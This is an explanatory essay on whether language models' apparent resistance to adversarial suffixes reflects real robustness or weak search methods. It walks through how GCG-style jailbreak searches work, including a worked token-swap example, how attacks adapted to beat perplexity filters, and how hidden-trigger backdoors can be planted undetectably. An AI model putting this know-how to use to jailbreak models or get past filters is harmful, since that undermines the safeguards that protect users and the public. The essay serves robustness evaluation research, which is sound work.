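# Whether language models' resistance to adversarial token sequences is real or reflects weak search methods

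## How adversarial text is searched for, and why a failed search is ambiguous

A large language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Companies that offer these models as chatbots train them further to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests, such as for help building a weapon. An adversarial prompt is an input designed to make the model produce what it was trained to refuse. People write some of these prompts themselves, as stories or role-plays. Others come from an automated search, and many of those contain an adversarial suffix, which is a short run of word fragments and punctuation that the attacker adds to the end of a plain request. The suffix is usually meaningless to a reader.

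Automated searches for adversarial suffixes often find nothing. There may be no working suffix, or the search may have missed one. The result looks the same either way, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to rely on the model. How hard it is to tell the two cases apart depends mostly on how the search works.

### Tokens, refusals and attackers

Before a model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The open models Llama-2 and Llama-3, which Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) attacked in *Functional Homotopy*, have vocabularies of 32,000 and 128,256 tokens. The model looks each token up in a table and replaces it with an embedding, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Token space is the set of all possible token sequences. Embedding space is the continuous space that contains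 the embeddings, and most points in it correspond to no token, so someone typing into a chat window cannot reach them.

Refusals come from a later round of training. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, describe the two usual techniques. Instruction tuning trains the model on tasks phrased as instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains the model towards the kinds of output that human judges prefer. Both techniques shift probabilities so that a refusal becomes the likely continuation of a harmful request, rather than installing a rule that blocks harmful text. An attacker tries to shift those probabilities back.

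The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, while in a prompt injection it is a third party who plants text in an email or web page that the model will process for an honest user. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) also sorts attackers by what they can see. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how any output would respond to a small change in any input. A black-box attacker can only send inputs, and gets back either the probabilities the model assigned or just the text of the reply. White-box access includes everything black-box access offers. For images, it is roughly right to infer that a failed white-box attack is the most reassuring kind of failure, at least if the attacker uses the access well, but the inference is much less reliable for text.

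The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which a judge decides that the attack got the unwanted output. It depends heavily on the judge. Carlini and colleagues counted any reply containing a chosen toxic word, even if the model then said it was only joking. Many researchers now use a second language model as the judge, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that such judges often count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even when the content is harmless. The ASR also depends on the number of tries. When Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested suffixes on commercial chatbots for *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, they set ChatGPT and Claude to give deterministic replies, but drew eight replies from Google's PaLM-2 and counted a success if any complied. *Comparison requires valid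 measurement* (2026) notes more generally that an ASR estimates some underlying quantity, and that people often compare two ASRs without checking that they estimate the same one.

### Why the search aims at the first few words

Searching directly for inputs that lead to harmful replies is hard for two reasons. Harmfulness has no formula, so an attacker can't differentiate it. Carlini and colleagues also note that checking a whole reply is slow, because it means generating the reply one token at a time and then computing gradients back through every step.

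So the attacker picks a short opening for the reply, typically a cheerful agreement that repeats the request, and searches for a suffix that makes this opening likely. The quantity to minimize is the token-forcing loss:

L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | context, x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the suffix, t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the chosen opening, and the context is everything the attacker doesn't change, including the request and the markers of the chat format. Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to one target token, given the ones before it, so the sum is the negative logarithm of the probability of the entire opening. If the opening had two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, its probability would be 0.1 and the loss would be about 2.3. A loss of zero would mean the model was certain to begin that way. One pass through the model gives all the terms,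 because the attacker supplies the target tokens instead of waiting for the model to generate them.

Zou and colleagues decided against using a complete harmful answer as the target because any request has many acceptable answers, and requiring one particular wording makes the problem unnecessarily hard. They also warn against targeting only the first word, since a suffix could make "Sure" more likely simply with an instruction to forget the request and tell a joke. Their target therefore repeats the request.

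Getting a model to begin by agreeing helps an attacker only if the model can't easily change course afterwards, and the models tested mostly could not. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared models before and after safety training and found that the training had changed the probabilities of the first few reply tokens far more than those of later ones. Llama-2's chat version opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of their harmful test instructions. When they started the reply themselves with the first tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens. Forcing the model to start with a refusal had the opposite effect. The base version of Llama-2, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when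 they made each reply open with "I apologize, but I cannot".

They attribute this to training, which gives models almost no practice in recovering. People who write example dialogues don't write refusals that start halfway through a harmful answer, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces the bad openings that feedback could penalize. Those experiments used models that are now old. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow in this sense, though it cites Qi and colleagues for the claim.

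The token-forcing loss is still a proxy for what the attacker wants. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model to minimize this loss, the model tended to produce the agreeable opening and little else, which a judge could fairly mark as a failed attack.

### One step of the standard search

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the search by Zou and colleagues, has been the standard suffix search ever since. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2024) traces GCG to two earlier methods, HotFlip and AutoPrompt. HotFlip replaced a token with whichever one the gradient ranked best, AutoPrompt drew several candidates from the top of that ranking, and GCG drew candidates for every position in the suffix at once.

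GCG relies on gradients, which describe the effect of small changes, but tokens can only be swapped whole. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) explains how GCG gets around this. GCG represents each token choice as a one-hot vector, which has one entry per vocabulary item, with a 1 for the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the same embedding as a lookup, but unlike a lookup, multiplication has a derivative. GCG can therefore compute how the loss would respond if the 1 shrank slightly and one of the 0s grew slightly, even though no real token is a mixture of two others.

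Take a vocabulary of six tokens with embeddings of only two numbers, and a suffix of two exclamation marks. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The loss is 4.0, so the target opening has a probability of about 1.8%. One forward pass through the model and one backward pass give a gradient for each position in embedding space, say (−0.4, 0.3) for the first and (0.2, −0.6) for the second. Multiplying these with each token's embedding and adding up gives the predicted change in loss for every possible swap:

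| Token | Embedding | Predicted change, first position | Predicted change, second position |
|---|---|---|---|
| ! (current) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| apple | (1, 0) | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| river | (0, 1) | +0.3 | −0.6 |
| seven | (−1, 1) | +0.7 | −0.8 |
| blue | (3, −1) | −1.5 | +1.2 |
| of | (0, −1) | −0.3 | +0.6 |

GCG now makes a shortlist for each position. If each list holds two tokens, "blue" and "apple" qualify for the first position, and "seven" and "river" for the second. The algorithm then randomly samples some of the four possible swaps, say "blue" in first position, "apple" in first position and "river" in second. It runs the model forward on each of the three altered suffixes and measures the real loss. Suppose this is 4.6 for "blue", 3.7 for "apple" and 3.1 for "river". The search keeps "river", so the suffix becomes "! river" and the probability of the target opening rises to about 4.5%.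 The next step begins with a new gradient.

"Blue" had by far the best prediction but raised the loss. This did no harm because the final choice is based on measured losses. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) takes advantage of this by replacing the gradient with a guess that takes less compute and leaving the rest of GCG unchanged. The opposite mistake does cause harm. If "of" in first position would have cut the loss to 2.5, the search would miss it, because "of" never made the shortlist and its loss was never measured.

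### How good a guide the gradient is

The prediction for "blue" was wrong because its embedding is far from that of the exclamation mark. A gradient gives the slope of the loss at the current point, and predicting the effect of a swap means extending that slope in a straight line to the new token. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) expresses this as a Taylor expansion, in which the true change equals the gradient's prediction plus a remainder that depends on the distance between the two embeddings. When the embeddings are far apart, the remainder can be much larger than the prediction. The paper also compares the predicted and actual rankings of shortlisted tokens over 640 samples, and reports a coefficient of 0.044, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

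In a more exhaustive check, Wang and colleagues tried every token in the vocabulary at four suffix positions for each of 20 harmful requests. They ranked the tokens by the loss each one produced and compared that ranking with the gradient's. Their measure of overlap runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top of the list. Random rankings scored about 0.50. The gradient scored between 0.503 and 0.517 on the four models they tested. For image models, the same comparison usually gives more than 0.90.

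Rando and colleagues call discrete text search "extremely inefficient and close to random search". That describes the ranking fairly but slightly understates the algorithm's effectiveness. Wang and colleagues also ran a version of GCG that picked its candidate tokens at random. After 500 steps on Llama-2, the gradient version had an ASR of 53.5% and the random version 28.0%. On Llama-3, the figures were 44.5% and 33.5%. A gradient step takes 85% longer, so a fairer comparison gives the random version nearly twice as many steps. With 1,000 steps, it reached 47.0% on Llama-3, slightly above the gradient version, but only 37.5% on Llama-2, still well below it.

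Cardoso and colleagues offer a plausible reason why a nearly useless gradient ranking can still help. They used GCG for a different purpose, to find text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of a small model, but the search is the same. Swaps that helped at all were spread almost evenly over the ranked shortlist, but those that helped a lot were concentrated near the top. Because the search tests hundreds of candidates and keeps one, an occasional very good swap is enough.

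They also found that GCG runs from the same starting text ended in different places. The typical spread between such runs was a fifth of the highest activation known from ordinary text. The search changes one token at a time and keeps the best change it finds, so it can get stuck in a local minimum, a suffix that no single available swap improves, even when a much better suffix is two or three swaps away. Where a run gets stuck depends on which candidate swaps it happened to draw. If this also holds for jailbreaks, and there is no obvious reason why it wouldn't, one failed run on one request is weak evidence that the model is resistant.

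### What the standard search costs and covers

Zou and colleagues use a suffix of 20 tokens and shortlist 256 candidate replacements for each position. Each step samples 512 of the resulting 5,120 swaps, so a 500-step search makes 256,000 queries to the model for a single request. Li and colleagues, in their work on Faster-GCG, found that about 6% of these queries go to suffixes the search had already tested. Later variants need far fewer queries.

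A 20-token suffix over Llama-2's vocabulary has about 640,000 one-token variations, so the standard budget of a quarter of a million queries for an entire attack would not cover every swap available at the first step. There are around 10^90 different 20-token suffixes. The search therefore samples a vanishingly small part of the space, guided by a signal that is right only slightly more often than chance. Its failure rules out very little by coverage alone, though this doesn't show that working suffixes exist.

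### Images, where the search usually works

Expectations about text attacks come mostly from work on image classifiers, which researchers had been attacking for years before chatbots. An image attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that helps the attack, and repeats. Because each change is small, the straight-line prediction of its effect is quite accurate. The attack doesn't have to shortlist candidates or test a batch of 512, so each step takes only about one forward and one backward pass. Carlini and colleagues used this method on chat models that accept images, optimizing the image to make the model begin its reply with a toxic phrase. The attack succeeded every time on all the models they tried, within 500 steps.

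Even so, researchers overestimated some defenses for image classifiers for a while. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference, all of which had looked strong against gradient attacks. Seven looked strong because of obfuscated gradients, meaning that they left the classifier's mistakes in place but disrupted the signal that attackers used to find them.

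One common design cleaned up the image before classification with a processing step that had no usable derivative, so a standard attack got no gradient through it and stalled. Other designs added randomness, so that a single gradient measured mostly noise, or chained so many computations together that the gradient became vanishingly small or extremely large. The attacks were often simple to fix. Since a cleaned-up image looks much like the original, the attacker can run the cleaning step as normal but compute the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough for the attack to work. With such corrections, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defenses completely and the seventh in part.

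The other two defenses had trained the classifier on adversarial images, and their accuracy did not collapse. One still classified 47% of images correctly under attack, and Athalye and colleagues accepted its original claims. Some of the resistance in image models was therefore real, but the original tests could not distinguish it from resistance that was only apparent.

Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms of a broken attack. It is suspicious if a black-box attack beats a white-box one, since the white-box attacker knows strictly more, or if random sampling finds failures that the gradient attack missed. An attacker who may change the picture without limit should always succeed, so a success rate below 100% in that setting points to a fault in the attack. This last check is the most useful because it has a known right answer, since replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a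 dog will change the label. It also carries over worst to suffixes, because nobody knows in advance whether any sequence of some 20 tokens will make a given model comply with a given request.

Text attackers are in some ways worse off than those early image attackers were. Text changes in jumps from one token to another, which makes gradients much less useful even without a defense designed to obscure them. There is also no simple fix like the one for the cleaning step. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues set out to break 12 defenses with whatever methods worked best. They still called gradient-based attacks on text unreliable and generally recommended other methods.

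### Two explanations for a near-zero score

The choice of search method alone can decide whether a model looks safe. Zou and colleagues ran four methods on Llama-2's 7-billion-parameter chat model, with the same 100 harmful requests, 20 free tokens and 500 steps each. Two older methods, GBDA and PEZ, succeeded on none of the requests, while AutoPrompt succeeded on 45% and GCG on 56%. A laboratory that used only GBDA and PEZ would have reported a success rate of zero. GCG's failure on the other 44% is ambiguous for the same reason, since a stronger method may succeed on those requests too.

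Carlini and colleagues ran into this problem earlier in 2023, before GCG existed. They tried GBDA and another search method, ARCA, on Vicuna, a chat model with some safety training, allowing 30 adversarial tokens. GBDA succeeded at most 1% of the time. ARCA succeeded 6% of the time with the tokens before the user's question and 8% with the tokens after it. But with the tokens before the question, ARCA reached only 2% on LLaMA, a related model with no safety training, so safety training can hardly explain the low score, at least in that setting.

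Carlini and colleagues give two possible explanations for the attacks' failure. Either the models are "truly robust to adversarial examples", or current attacks are "insufficiently powerful to evaluate the robustness of aligned models". Both explanations are consistent with a success rate near zero, so the rate alone can't distinguish between them, and running the same attack on more requests would only measure it more precisely. Carlini and colleagues favored the second explanation because, in a separate test, the attacks mostly failed to find solutions to problems that brute force had already solved.

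## Three meanings of "robust": no bad input exists, none can be found, none is worth the cost

Carlini and colleagues wondered whether language models might be "truly robust", meaning that no adversarial prompt exists. People who call a model robust often mean something weaker, for instance that nobody has broken it yet or that breaking it takes too much effort. A model can be robust in one sense but not another, so it helps to define the senses before asking what a failed search is evidence for.

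### Existence, search and cost

True robustness is a property of a model over all its inputs. An exact definition requires a set of allowed inputs, a maximum length of L tokens, a judge that labels replies as harmful or harmless, and a small probability e. The model is truly robust if, for every allowed input x of at most L tokens,

Pr(the judge labels the model's reply to x as harmful) ≤ e

The definition uses a probability because chatbots usually pick words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and an answer the next.

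Resistance to search also depends on the attackers. For a given class of attackers, a compute limit C and a small probability d, a model is resistant if no attacker in the class using at most C has a chance above d of finding an allowed input that breaks the inequality. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) sets this up as a game for classifiers. One player trains a classifier and draws a fresh test input. The attacker receives the input, may query the classifier, and wins by returning a slightly altered input that the classifier misclassifies.

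In the economic sense, a model is robust if a successful attack costs more than it is worth to the attacker. If each attempt costs c and works with probability p, the attacker expects to spend c/p per success. At $2 per attempt and a 1% success rate, that is $200, which deters anyone who values the result at less.

A model with no bad inputs resists every search, whatever the budget, but a model can resist a particular search and still have bad inputs. Whether an attack is worth its cost depends on the attacker. A $50 compute bill will deter most people who only want a funny screenshot, but even a $10,000 bill won't deter someone who values the answer at $1 million.

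*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness as the largest change in a model's output that any allowed change to its input can cause. A successful attack gives a lower bound on this number. A mathematical certificate gives an upper bound, but a failed attack does not.

### How the verdict depends on the details

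A standard language model gives every token a probability above zero, so with e = 0 no model would pass unless its software cut off the unlikely tokens. A small positive e is more reasonable, but an attacker could still succeed by repeating a prompt. If a prompt gets a harmful reply 1% of the time, someone who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

Raising the length limit L can only make true robustness harder to achieve, because all the shorter inputs are still allowed. A model could be truly robust to inputs of up to 50 tokens and still fail at 50,000. Rando and colleagues mention attacks that use very long inputs to weaken a model's safeguards.

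The judge matters at least as much. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, compared six automated judges with their own hand labels for 2,000 replies. The judge they used for their main results was right 92% of the time, but it missed 18% of the successful jailbreaks and raised a false alarm on 4% of the other replies. Another judge missed 52% of the successful jailbreaks. A search scored by such a judge can succeed and still be counted as a failure. False alarms are a bigger problem for true robustness, which covers every allowed input. Among 10^90 possible suffixes, even a judge that very rarely raises false alarms will almost certainly raise at least one, and the model will fail the definition because of the judge's error.

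Some cases would be awkward even with a perfect judge. Rando and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the model to repeat a harmful text that the user typed in. The reply is harmful if judged by its words alone, so the model isn't truly robust. But the user already had the text and gains nothing, so such an attack is never worth the effort.

Boreiko and colleagues also show what happens when the set of allowed inputs shrinks. They wanted to exclude gibberish with a rule that doesn't depend on any particular language model, so they counted how often each pair of neighboring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. The estimated probability of a token, given the one before it, is the count of the pair divided by the count of the first token, with a small correction for pairs that never occur. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is under these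 estimates. For a window of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs, it is

PPL = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p₇)^(1/7)

where p₁ to p₇ are the estimated probabilities of the second to eighth tokens. A prompt is allowed if the perplexity stays below 38,276 as the window slides along it. The researchers chose this limit so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass. It is generous, since a model that considered all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary equally likely would give any text a perplexity of 32,000.

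They then ran several attacks on 300 harmful requests. The strongest was PRS, a random search for a suffix inside a hand-written template. Without the filter, PRS had an ASR of 82% on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model, whose weights stayed the same throughout. The filter blocked nearly all of these prompts, so testing it only against existing prompts would have given an ASR near zero. When the researchers changed PRS to consider only token swaps that pass the filter, its ASR was 63%. In a smaller test with 50 requests, they tightened the filter's limit until only 95% of ordinary text passed, and the ASR of PRS then stayed around 25% or lower.

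The restriction matters in practice only if the provider enforces it, because real attackers otherwise have no reason to keep perplexity low. But enforcement can block many requests that aren't in English. The lenient version of the filter rejected 0.3% of the harmful requests in English, 29% of their German translations and 69% of the Finnish ones. A provider can always get closer to true robustness by accepting fewer inputs, since a model that accepts none is trivially robust.

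### A model with one secret string

Suppose a developer draws a string of 20 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 and builds a model that refuses every harmful request unless the prompt contains this string, in which case it complies with anything. The model is not robust in the first sense, because an adversarial prompt exists.

An attacker who can only send prompts and read replies has to guess the string from about 10^90 possibilities, and a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one. If each query tests one string, the 256,000 queries of a standard GCG run have about 2 chances in 10^85 of finding it, so for practical purposes the model is fully resistant to search by such attackers.

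An attacker who has the weights may do much better, since the weights could contain the string in readable form. The developer could prevent this by storing only a hash of the string, as websites do with passwords. A hash is a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the original but practically impossible to reverse. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves related results for classifiers, under standard cryptographic assumptions. One construction uses digital signatures, and someone who can only query the altered classifier can't feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original. Another works for certain simple networks and hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and training data.

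Efficient tests may be unable to distinguish a perfectly robust classifier from one in which every input has an adversarial example. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this follows if an undetectable backdoor exists for a training method that always produces perfectly robust classifiers. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models that behave normally unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger.

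A very short program that only prints the secret string breaks the model with almost no effort, so the definition of resistance must exclude it. This requires fixing the class of attackers before the developer draws the string, then calculating d over all the strings the developer might have drawn. In the game by Garg and colleagues, training a fresh classifier serves this purpose. But Llama-2 is a single published model that nobody will redraw. For such a model, "every attacker in the class" can only mean every method people have thought of so far, so any claim of resistance is provisional.

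The secret-string model's resistance can fairly be called an artifact if the tester concludes from it that no bad input exists, but not if the tester concludes only that attackers with this access won't find one. An artifact is a result that comes from the measuring instrument, not from the thing measured. If a better optimizer with the same access and budget would have found an adversarial prompt, the apparent robustness was an artifact of the weaker optimizer. The search for the secret string wasn't weak, because no method limited to queries can beat guessing. Its failure still doesn't show that no adversarial prompt exists.

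A long random password is considered secure even though a correct guess exists, because finding it would take too long. Likewise, any method that encrypts long messages with a short key is breakable with unlimited computation, as Garg and colleagues note, but people rely on such methods all the time. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) applies the same reasoning to adversarial examples, saying that their existence "is not an issue" if they are computationally hard to find.

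Garg and colleagues proved that a classifier can have adversarial examples that are infeasible to find. They start with a classifier that has adversarial examples and attach a short digital signature to each input. A new classifier rejects any input whose signature is invalid. An attacker who alters the input therefore has to forge a new signature, which is infeasible with limited compute but possible by exhaustive search with unlimited compute. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) proves that computational difficulty can't help the defender in some settings, because an efficient attack finds adversarial examples.

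Ordinary chatbots differ from passwords in ways that favor the attacker. The person who sets a random password knows how many guesses a thief will need, but nobody designed a chatbot's adversarial prompts or knows how many there are. A half-right password also gets the same response as a completely wrong one, whereas a chatbot's token-forcing loss often falls a little as the suffix improves, which tells the attacker that the search is getting closer.

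### Whether a day of computing counts as security

Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks a lot of compute to test whether defenses work, not how long breaking them takes. They accept that security can rest on computational difficulty, as it does in cryptography. But they argue that a defense that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours "should not be viewed as providing true complexity-theoretic security".

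*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) draws on a tradition in computer security that rates a system by its work factor, the effort it takes to break in. It compares a hypothetical model that complies with a harmful request immediately with another that resists nine attempts and complies on the tenth. Both have an attack success rate of 100% after ten attempts, though the second took ten times as much work to break. The paper concludes that defenders should try to make attacks too much work for realistic attackers rather than aim for perfect robustness.

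Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Nasr and colleagues are interested in resistance to search with a very large C. Ehghaghi and colleagues are interested in deterrence, but they measured only the cost of attacks and acknowledge that they didn't weigh what a jailbreak is worth. They also acknowledge leaving out adaptive attacks, which would probably have lowered the costs.

Researchers disagree about defenses that make attacks take somewhat more compute without making them fail. Boreiko and colleagues compared their token-pair filter with an older kind, in which the target model calculates the perplexity of the prompt. On 50 requests, the adapted PRS attack succeeded 62% of the time against either filter. The median attack took about 5 × 10^16 FLOPs against the token-pair filter and 2.3 × 10^17 against the older one, or 4.5 times as many. The older filter is therefore the better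 deterrent, but Boreiko and colleagues say it creates a "false sense" of robustness, because testers with a fixed compute budget will fail to find jailbreaks that are still there. They prefer a defense that takes little compute to attack, partly because researchers can then test it properly.

Making attacks harder to compute protects a model only if they stay hard. Adding one token to a random password multiplies the number of possibilities by 32,000, so a faster computer barely helps an attacker guess it. But a defense that takes a GPU-day to break today may take an hour once someone improves the search. Attackers can also share what they find. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes that worked on many requests and on several models, and later attackers only need to copy them. So Nasr and colleagues seem right about serious threats, where a day of computing is a small expense compared with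 what the attacker hopes to gain. Ehghaghi and colleagues have the better argument for petty misuse, where people give up easily.

### Objectives that researchers can measure

In two position papers from early 2025, Rando and colleagues and Schwinn and colleagues attribute much of the confusion to the choice of problem. Image researchers had a narrow task, with a fixed limit on how much each pixel could change and an obvious test of success. Even that problem remains largely unsolved after a decade. Jailbreak researchers usually place no limit on the input and have no formal definition of harm, so two groups can report different results without contradicting each other.

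Schwinn and colleagues add that the usual tests mix up robustness with alignment, which here means what the developer trained the model to do. Some benchmarks count the reproduction of copyrighted text as a harm, but some developers never trained their models to avoid it. Such a model gets a bad robustness score for doing what it does without any attack. They propose narrower tests, such as whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which are easy to detect, or how far it can raise the probability of one fixed reply. They also suggest training a model to withhold a key unless it receives a hidden input, much like the secret-string model. Researchers would then know in advance that a solution exists. (The hidden input would have to leave some trace for a clever search to follow, or every attack would fail equally.)

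Both papers discuss the objection that narrow tests may miss real dangers. Schwinn and colleagues mention that people jailbroke most leading models just by putting harmful requests in the past tense, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed. Narrow tests alone therefore can't show whether a product is safe, but they are enough to show whether search methods are weak. Either some input of at most L tokens makes a model give one particular reply with a probability of at least one half, or no such input exists, and no judge is needed to decide which is true.

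### Why finding a prompt is NP-complete

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) proves a theorem about almost exactly this question. A "hard" prompt is made of real tokens, unlike a "soft" prompt, which is made of arbitrary points in embedding space. Given a transformer (the type of network behind current language models), a list of queries with desired answers, and a number α, the problem is to decide whether a single hard prompt, placed before each query, can bring the average loss on those answers down to α or less. The loss is the negative log-probability of the answer, as in a suffix search. The prompt's length may be at most c × n^d, where n is the length of the longest answer and c and d are given constants (this d is unrelated to the probability above).

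Yu and colleagues showed that this problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. This problem is in NP because checking a prompt only requires running the model. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time method for any of them would give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe no such method exists.

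To prove that the prompt problem is this hard, Yu and colleagues translated a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into it. A 3-SAT formula has variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. For any such formula, they construct a transformer with one token for each variable and one for each clause:

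1. The prompt encodes the values. A variable counts as true if its token makes up a large enough share of the text, and as false if the token is absent or nearly so.
2. The attention layer, which combines information from different positions, averages over the text and so measures these shares.
3. The desired answer is a fixed sequence of clause tokens. At each step, the model gives the next token a high probability only if the corresponding clause is true. For "a or b or not c", the prompt has to contain plenty of a or b, or practically no c.
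4. The limit α is ln 2, so the whole answer must have a probability of at least one half.

A prompt that meets the limit contains a solution to the formula. If no prompt meets the limit, the only assignments left to check are all true and all false, which can be checked quickly. A fast method for finding out whether such a prompt exists would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. The construction needs only one query and one answer, so the theorem holds even for a single pair. It also holds if the model always picks the most likely next token.

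*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the problem of deciding whether there is any text that a given transformer accepts. Without a limit on the text's length, the problem is undecidable for some idealized transformers, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. With a limit, it is decidable, and it is NP-complete if running time is measured against the limit itself. Real models store numbers with a fixed number of bits, which makes the problem decidable even without a length limit, though still extremely hard in the worst case.

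NP-completeness is a worst-case result, meaning that no fast method of attack works for every transformer, including the ones that Yu and colleagues built to encode difficult formulas. But many formulas are easy to solve. For example, if "a" appears in every clause, setting it to true satisfies the formula. A trained model may be easy to attack too, particularly if it has many adversarial prompts. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to a single fixed model, because it concerns how running time grows over an infinite family of increasingly large problems.

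Experience with other attacks supports this. Schwinn and colleagues note that finding the worst-case change to an input is NP-hard in most practical settings, yet simple gradient attacks routinely defeat undefended image classifiers, and even GCG often succeeded against Llama-2. Attackers need only a prompt that works, not the best possible one, and Yu and colleagues say that their results on optimal prompts don't extend to the good but suboptimal prompts that practical searches find.

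Cryptographers need a stronger property, average-case hardness, in which problems drawn at random in some practical way are almost always hard. Garg and colleagues proved that their kind of robustness needs it too. If attackers with unlimited compute can break a classifier noticeably more often than efficient attackers can, and a computer can generate the classifier's test inputs efficiently, then there must be an efficient way to generate logical formulas that nearly always have solutions no efficient algorithm can find. A password has this kind of hardness because someone chose it at random. Nobody has shown that ordinary safety training gives a language model comparable hardness.

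## Whether adversarial prompts must exist: theorems, counting, exhaustive search and certificates

Mathematics has not settled whether language models must have adversarial prompts, so a failed search is hard to interpret. A proof that every model has them would show that every failed search was too weak, while a developer who could prove that a particular model has none would make searching it unnecessary. The existing theorems that predict adversarial prompts make assumptions that fit ordinary chatbots only loosely, and the proofs of absence cover a narrow set of inputs.

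### A theorem about mixtures

The best-known argument that adversarial prompts must exist comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They score every sentence between −1 and +1 on some behavior, such as politeness, with −1 the worst. A model's score is the average over the sentences it might write next. They then split the model's probability distribution over texts into two parts:

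P = a P₋ + (1 − a) P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved distribution, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and a is the weight of P₋ before anyone has typed a prompt. It is as if one of the two were chosen at random to generate the whole text, P₋ with probability a and P₊ with probability 1 − a. As the text grows, it becomes easier to tell which one was chosen. A passage that is 1,000 times likelier under P₋ than under P₊ multiplies the odds on P₋ by 1,000. The user's prompt counts as the start of the text, so an attacker can shift the continuation towards P₋ by typing what P₋ would have produced.

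How fast this works depends on b, the distinguishability of the two parts. Suppose someone draws sentences one after another from the ill-behaved part. Each new sentence must, on average, raise the natural logarithm of the odds by more than b, however many sentences came before it. The ill-behaved part must also stay bad, with an average score no higher than some negative number g, whatever prompt it follows. Wolf and colleagues proved that under these conditions there is a prompt of

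n = (1/b)(log 1/a + log 1/e + log 4)

sentences that brings the whole model's score below g + e, where e is any small margin.

If a is one in a billion, b is 5 and e is 0.1, the formula gives 4.9, so five sentences are enough. Safety training that reduced a by a factor of 1,000 would add only 1.4 sentences. Generating 100 replies and showing the user only the best would add 0.9. A system prompt that tells the model to behave well helps more, because the guaranteed length grows in proportion to the length of the system prompt.

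### Whether a refusing chatbot meets the premises

Splitting a model into two parts assumes little, since almost any distribution can be split somehow. The stronger assumption is that one fixed weight a works for texts of every length while the ill-behaved part stays bad throughout.

If every sentence a model writes has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, regardless of what came before, harmful output is always possible but no prompt makes it likelier. The theorem doesn't apply to such a model, because the model contains no ill-behaved part of the required kind. That part would produce harmful sentences repeatedly, and the probability that the model does so shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer, eventually falling below any fixed a. The paper's abstract describes the result as covering any behavior with a nonzero probability, "within the limits of this framework", and this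 example shows why that qualification is important.

Real chatbots are probably more like the models the theorem describes than like this imaginary one. Qi and colleagues found that a reply that begins badly tends to continue badly, which is the kind of persistence the theorem requires. But developers could train away at least some of this persistence.

Distinguishability is hard to check because nobody can extract the two parts from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins. The 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model served as the well-behaved part, and a copy they fine-tuned to behave badly served as the ill-behaved part. For a trait they call agreeableness, they estimated b at about 20. Across all their experiments, b ranged from 5 to 20 and log 1/a from 18 to 30. With e at 0.1, those ranges give a guaranteed length of one to seven sentences.

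They then fed the chat model sentences written by the badly behaved copy. The chat model's own score turned negative after roughly the three sentences that their fitted values predicted, so the mechanism operates in a real model. But they tested only agreeableness and opposition to immigration. A model can drift into a disagreeable tone without ever having learned to resist it, whereas developers directly train models to refuse to explain how to build a weapon.

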